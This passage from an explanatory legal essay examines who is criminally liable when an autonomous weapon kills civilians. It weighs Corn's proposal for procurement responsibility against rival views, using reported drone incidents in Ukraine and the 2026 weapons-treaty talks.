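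Their standard departs less from existing law than it first appears, because a court applying "should have known" can already ask what a reasonable commander would have known. In practice, there is not yet a settled body of experience from which to answer that question. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, similarly complains that published Australian doctrine has not yet stated the standard for judging a commander who authorises a strike recommended by AI.

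### Whether commanders will want these weapons

Corn suspects that commanders may refuse to use soldier-like machines even if the law permits them, because the US Army relies on mission command. Under this practice, commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, but leave them to work out how. This takes trust, which leaders build by training and serving with their people. Subordinates who understand what their commander wants can then abandon a failing plan or seize an unexpected chance. A commander cannot build that relationship with a machine whose reasoning he cannot influence. Corn says this may be the "Achilles heel" of autonomous weapons, and the same lack of influence leads him to propose procurement responsibility.

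He is not very sure of this prediction. Elsewhere in the chapter he expects commanders to be eager for any technology that spares their troops, and he admits that he can only speculate about how they will eventually respond.

Earlier American experience partly supports the prediction, though the reasons were mostly different. Deveraux describes an anti-ship Tomahawk missile, developed in the 1980s, that could search for an enemy vessel by itself. The United States never fired it at an enemy. A later air-launched weapon passed its tests, but the Pentagon did not field it because its leaders feared unintended attacks. Commanders were also reluctant to waste an expensive missile on a search that might find nothing, but cheap drones have largely removed that objection.

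By 2026 armed forces were adopting simpler autonomous weapons. A drone maker in Ukraine, quoted by Castellanos-Jankiewicz, said of using them in a selected area, "We just launch it". A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations event said that the US military was using some of its new autonomous weapons in the war with Iran. Hegseth promoted an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. In July the Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, which tracks drones and automatically aims a gun at them, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026). Automatic aiming alone does not make a weapon autonomous if a person still decides when to fire.

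These purchases and deployments show that armed forces will accept a good deal of autonomy without the kind of trust that mission command requires. They do not disprove Corn's prediction, which concerns machines that would replace human subordinates. A drone that searches a field for targets does a job closer to a missile's, and a commander does not need it to understand his intentions. Corn predicted reluctance, but in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's directive, worries less about killer drones than about generals who trust their dashboards too much.

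## After an unlawful attack: who is liable, and is there an accountability gap?

To find out whether anyone committed a crime, an investigator can start with the attack and work back to the weapon's approval. Corn sets out no procedure for this, but his argument suggests asking these questions in order:

1. What did the weapon hit, and what did the people who launched it know? Civilian deaths do not prove a violation by themselves.
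2. Did anyone intend to kill civilians?
3. Did the commander keep to the approved limits and take the precautions available to him?
4. Did the tests cover conditions like those of the attack, and would better tests have revealed the failure?
5. Who approved the weapon, and what had the engineers and lawyers told him?
6. Does the state owe the victims compensation, even if nobody is guilty?

The investigator should not stop at the first culprit, since the commander and the official may both be at fault.

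### One attack in four versions

Suppose a defence ministry approves a drone that finds and attacks armoured vehicles on its own, but only in open country. The drone fires on a tractor pulling a trailer and kills the nine civilians riding in it.

| What went wrong | Who is liable under present law | Who is liable under Corn's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The commander aimed the drone at the civilians | The commander | The commander |
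| The commander used the drone in a town, hoping to hit armoured vehicles | The commander, if prosecutors can prove the state of mind that the court requires | The commander (an inference, since Corn does not discuss this case) |
| The commander kept to the limits, but the testers had never tried the drone on a tractor | Probably nobody | The official who approved the drone |
| The commander kept to the limits, the tests were sound, and no competent expert would have foreseen the failure | Nobody | Nobody |

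The commander who used the drone in a town is hard to convict of a war crime. The Rome Statute covers intentionally directing an attack against civilians, but he was trying to hit armoured vehicles. It also covers launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm, but he may have believed the drone would not cause such harm. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, however, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians. The verdict might therefore depend on which court tries the case. A court martial could more easily convict him of disobeying the limits.

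The official who relied on careless tests is hard to hold liable under present law, because he commanded nobody in the field and wanted no civilians dead. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), Marta Bo cites the legal scholar Paola Gaeta's suggestion that if the duty to review new weapons also binds the individuals involved, a serious breach could make them criminally responsible. But the treaty addresses that duty to states. Corn's proposal changes who is liable only in this version of the case, where the official relied on careless tests.

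When the failure was unforeseeable, nobody is criminally liable, even under Corn's proposal. Critics would call this an accountability gap, meaning an unlawful killing for which no person is properly liable. A defender could reply that the killing was a lawful accident, because the law imposes duties on people and everyone involved had met theirs.

Moral blame may extend further than criminal guilt, which requires a defined offence. In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman rejects the philosopher Robert Sparrow's claim that nobody could reasonably be blamed if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. He argues that our moral understanding of war is enough to assign blame for any wrongful killing by such a weapon.

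Whether a failure counts as foreseeable depends heavily on how precisely a court describes it. Any official who approves such a drone can foresee that it will sometimes mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one, so a description that general would make almost every official liable. A detailed description would excuse almost all of them, since hardly anyone can foresee that the drone will mistake one particular trailer, in a certain light, for an armoured car. Corn's phrase "objectively foreseeable" does not settle which description to use. A court could instead ask whether competent testers would have found that kind of error often enough to refuse approval.

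### A machine cannot commit a crime

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) concludes that in most cases neither the programmer, the manufacturer, the commander nor the robot would end up in court. Command responsibility requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and a machine cannot commit one because it cannot form criminal intent. A commander also cannot punish a machine. This is a serious objection to Corn's proposal, which is based on command responsibility.

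Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous cyber weapons and command responsibility*, defend applying command responsibility to commanders who use these weapons. But a defendant would object that software is not a subordinate in the legal sense. The Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, and the defendant would ask them to read Article 28 just as strictly.

Corn could give a better answer, because he wants to change the law. His test for the official's liability requires that the weapon "produces" a violation of the law of armed conflict, and it does not mention a crime by the weapon. Legislators could make it an offence to approve a weapon after inadequate checks if the weapon then makes an attack that would have been unlawful for a soldier with the same information. Prosecutors would not have to attribute a guilty mind to a machine. The offence would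 take its purpose from command responsibility without depending on that doctrine's wording.

Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), gives a different reason for not treating the machine as the criminal. He argues that autonomous weapons do not really decide anything, because they carry out targeting rules that people gave them. When one kills, the people who chose which kinds of target it would attack have decided to kill. But this does not establish the intent that a war crime usually requires, since the people who told the drone to destroy armoured vehicles did not decide to kill a family on a trailer.

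### Bad approvals are usually careless, not malicious

War crimes usually require intent or knowledge. An official who approves a weapon after poor tests normally hopes it will work, so it may seem wrong to put him in the same category as someone who shot prisoners.

However, this area of law already includes negligence. The "should have known" test covers careless generals, and many countries punish careless killing as a form of manslaughter. Civilian officials present a greater difficulty because Article 28 treats them more leniently. Corn would hold them to the stricter military standard without giving them a general's power over the forces.

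Corn also says the official will bear responsibility "for the violation", which seems to mean convicting him of the unlawful attack itself. A separate offence of grossly inadequate validation, with its own penalties, would describe his fault more accurately and still give him a personal reason to demand better tests. If a tester had warned him about tractors and he signed anyway, prosecutors could seek a heavier penalty for recklessness.

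Bo expects the law to move in this direction. If people mostly supervise AI, their typical fault will be an omission, and courts will have to ask what risks those supervisors could foresee and understand. This is a prediction, so a careless official today could still say he had committed no recognised crime.

Criminal liability could also make officials too cautious. An official could go to prison for approving a bad weapon but not for rejecting a good one, so he would be safer keeping a machine out of service even if it would kill fewer civilians than the soldiers it replaced.

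### Old approvals and many hands

Suppose an official approves the drone in 2027, a contractor retrains its software in 2029, and the army fits a new camera in 2030. The drone kills the people on the trailer in 2031, after the official has retired. Command responsibility depends on control over the forces, which the official no longer has. Corn's proposed offence would therefore have to cover the act of approval.

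The official's lawyers would also argue that the retraining or the camera caused the deaths. Bo notes that this problem of intervening causes arises when a long time passes between a decision and a killing, and that courts often resolve it by asking what was foreseeable. With some kinds of AI, investigators may be unable to work out the cause at all. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how responsibility gets lost even in ordinary targeting, where the analyst blames pressure from the commander, the commander blames the analyst's information, and everyone can feel innocent.

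Corn would hold one person responsible, the official who approved the weapon. For that to work, a state would need a rule like the Pentagon's requiring new approval after substantial changes, and it would have to keep the test results for each version of the software. Whoever approved the retrained drone in 2029 would then answer for its new errors, while the official who approved the original in 2027 would answer only for defects that were already there. If several officials had to sign, a court could judge each one on the part he was supposed to check.

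Studies of air accidents that Bo cites suggest why Corn's focus on approval is useful. They found that people kept blaming pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying. Investigators may be similarly tempted to blame the nearest officer for a defective weapon. But an official who signs at the end of a long process can also become a scapegoat.

### Who would bring the case

The government that approved the weapon would often have to decide whether to prosecute its own official. Bo notes that few criminal cases have dealt with how armed forces conduct attacks, and that as of 2025 none had dealt with war crimes committed with autonomous weapons or other AI targeting systems.

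States are reluctant to bring criminal charges even when no autonomous weapon is involved. In October 2015 an American gunship crew attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after mistaking it for a building held by the Taliban, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. It said the attack was not a war crime because the crew had not intended to hit a hospital.

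An international court can sometimes act instead. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Sergei Shoigu, Russia's former defence minister, over strikes on Ukraine's power grid, so high office does not prevent charges. But the court can apply only the crimes and forms of liability in its statute, which do not include procurement responsibility. Corn's proposal would need an amendment to the statute or new national laws, approved by the states whose officials could be prosecuted.

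Weak enforcement is a problem throughout the law of armed conflict, and a rule can change behaviour without many trials. An official who must sign his name may ask for another month of tests, and a government lawyer can cite the offence when advising him to wait. But Corn relies on officials fearing personal liability, and they will have less to fear if nobody is ever charged. In that respect this objection is more damaging than the doctrinal ones, because legislators cannot fix it with better drafting.

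### Whether soldiers leave the same gap

Heller, who has advised the International Criminal Court's prosecutor on war crimes, thinks critics greatly overstate the accountability problem. A soldier who destroys a civilian vehicle because he mistakes it for a tank commits no war crime. Neither does one who fires a normally reliable missile that malfunctions and kills civilians. According to Heller, the accountability gap for autonomous weapons is worrying only if it is larger than the existing gap for human soldiers, and he expects better target recognition to make it smaller.

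Kunduz supports Corn's claim that an accountability gap already exists. But the size of the gap depends on the number of attacks as well as the error rate. Suppose soldiers make two wrongful but unpunishable attacks in every 1,000, and a machine makes one. If the machine is so cheap that the army attacks three times as often, the expected number of such attacks rises from two to three.

Bo accepts that the gap exists but objects to treating it as inevitable. She also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison, because there are no good statistics on how often people make targeting mistakes, and machines increasingly influence those mistakes. She cites reporting on Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as suspected militants. One source said that staff spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. Bo would examine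 the errors that people and machines make as a single system.

Her example exposes a weakness in Corn's proposal. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because a person authorises each strike, so procurement responsibility would not apply to the official who approved the system. A government could escape the new liability by adding an operator who approves whatever the machine recommends. Legislators could prevent this by extending the offence to systems that recommend targets. A system-wide investigation would help identify everyone who contributed to an error, though a criminal court would still have to prove each defendant's own fault.

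### The reported killings in Ukraine

The earlier of two reported incidents took place near Bakhmut in 2024. Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to find and attack targets without any link to an operator, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker who described the mission to New Scientist. Human-piloted drones later inspected the area and found what he called "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

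No one has reported civilian deaths there, so there is no known unlawful killing to investigate. But Kokhanovskyy also said that "everything it sees will be killed". If that is accurate, the drones could not have spared a soldier who was wounded or trying to surrender, which Corn would require them to do. Whether the mission was lawful would then depend largely on who was in the area. Ukraine also bans fully autonomous systems from making the final decision to target people, and the report does not identify who authorised this exception or what tests were done beforehand.

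The other incident killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that Russian drones attacked a petrol station. Ukrainian investigators found no antennas for contact with an operator, and say the drones' code showed which kinds of target they were trained to recognise. They believe an operator sent each drone towards a chosen place, where it selected its own final target, such as a propane tank. The evidence comes from one side in the war, although New York Times reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones.

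Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that the drone hit a wall on its way to the petrol station and that its wreckage killed the three people. If so, the drone's choice of target may not have caused the deaths. An investigator would need to know whether its navigation failed and whether tests had shown that it could avoid buildings.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended these deaths, since the operators selected a category of target and not a particular victim. But if the petrol station was purely civilian, the people who deliberately sent drones to attack it may have committed a war crime whether or not they wanted anyone to die, and convicting them would not require procurement responsibility. If the station was a lawful military target, an investigator would have to ask what precautions they took and how much civilian harm they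 expected.

Ukraine says that Russia had been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. If so, the official who allowed the trials would be an obvious suspect under Corn's proposal, because officials should find out whether a weapon works before allowing its use in a city full of civilians. The public accounts do not identify that official, the commander or the operators, or describe any earlier tests or limits on use.

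### Making companies and states pay

Castellanos-Jankiewicz proposes a treaty with enforceable duties for states that field unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them. He worries that after jamming cuts a drone's link, only decisions made before launch can matter to a court, and the operators may never have seen the actual target. Corn's proposal deals with part of this problem, because the approving official also decides before launch, but it does not cover companies.

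A company's liability should depend on what it contributed. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drones costs a few hundred dollars, and its maker may not know who ends up using it, but a firm that trains a drone to find propane tanks knows much more. In the United States, contractors can often defend themselves against lawsuits by showing they followed the government's specifications, so a treaty or statute would have to limit that defence.

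Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do, and requires it to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. The family of someone killed by a carelessly tested weapon would therefore not have to prove which engineer or official was at fault. They would still struggle to sue a foreign government, because the International Court of Justice upheld states' immunity in 2012 even for claims about wartime atrocities. Compensation also comes from public funds, so it gives an official less reason to be careful than the prospect of prison does.

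If a failure was unforeseeable, there may be no violation and so no duty to pay. The law professor Rebecca Crootof, whom Bo quotes on the law's "built-in accountability gap", proposes that states also compensate civilians for harm from lawful attacks. That would help the families of the people on the trailer even if nobody deserved punishment, and it could work alongside Corn's proposal.

States could have agreed to start negotiating binding rules at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva in November 2026. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate for a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument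 or were open to negotiating one.

The parties instead told a group of governmental experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and postponed deciding whether it would be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. Even a binding text might regulate the weapons without making careless approval a crime. For now, a state that wants to hold people responsible for procurement decisions would have to do so through its own law.
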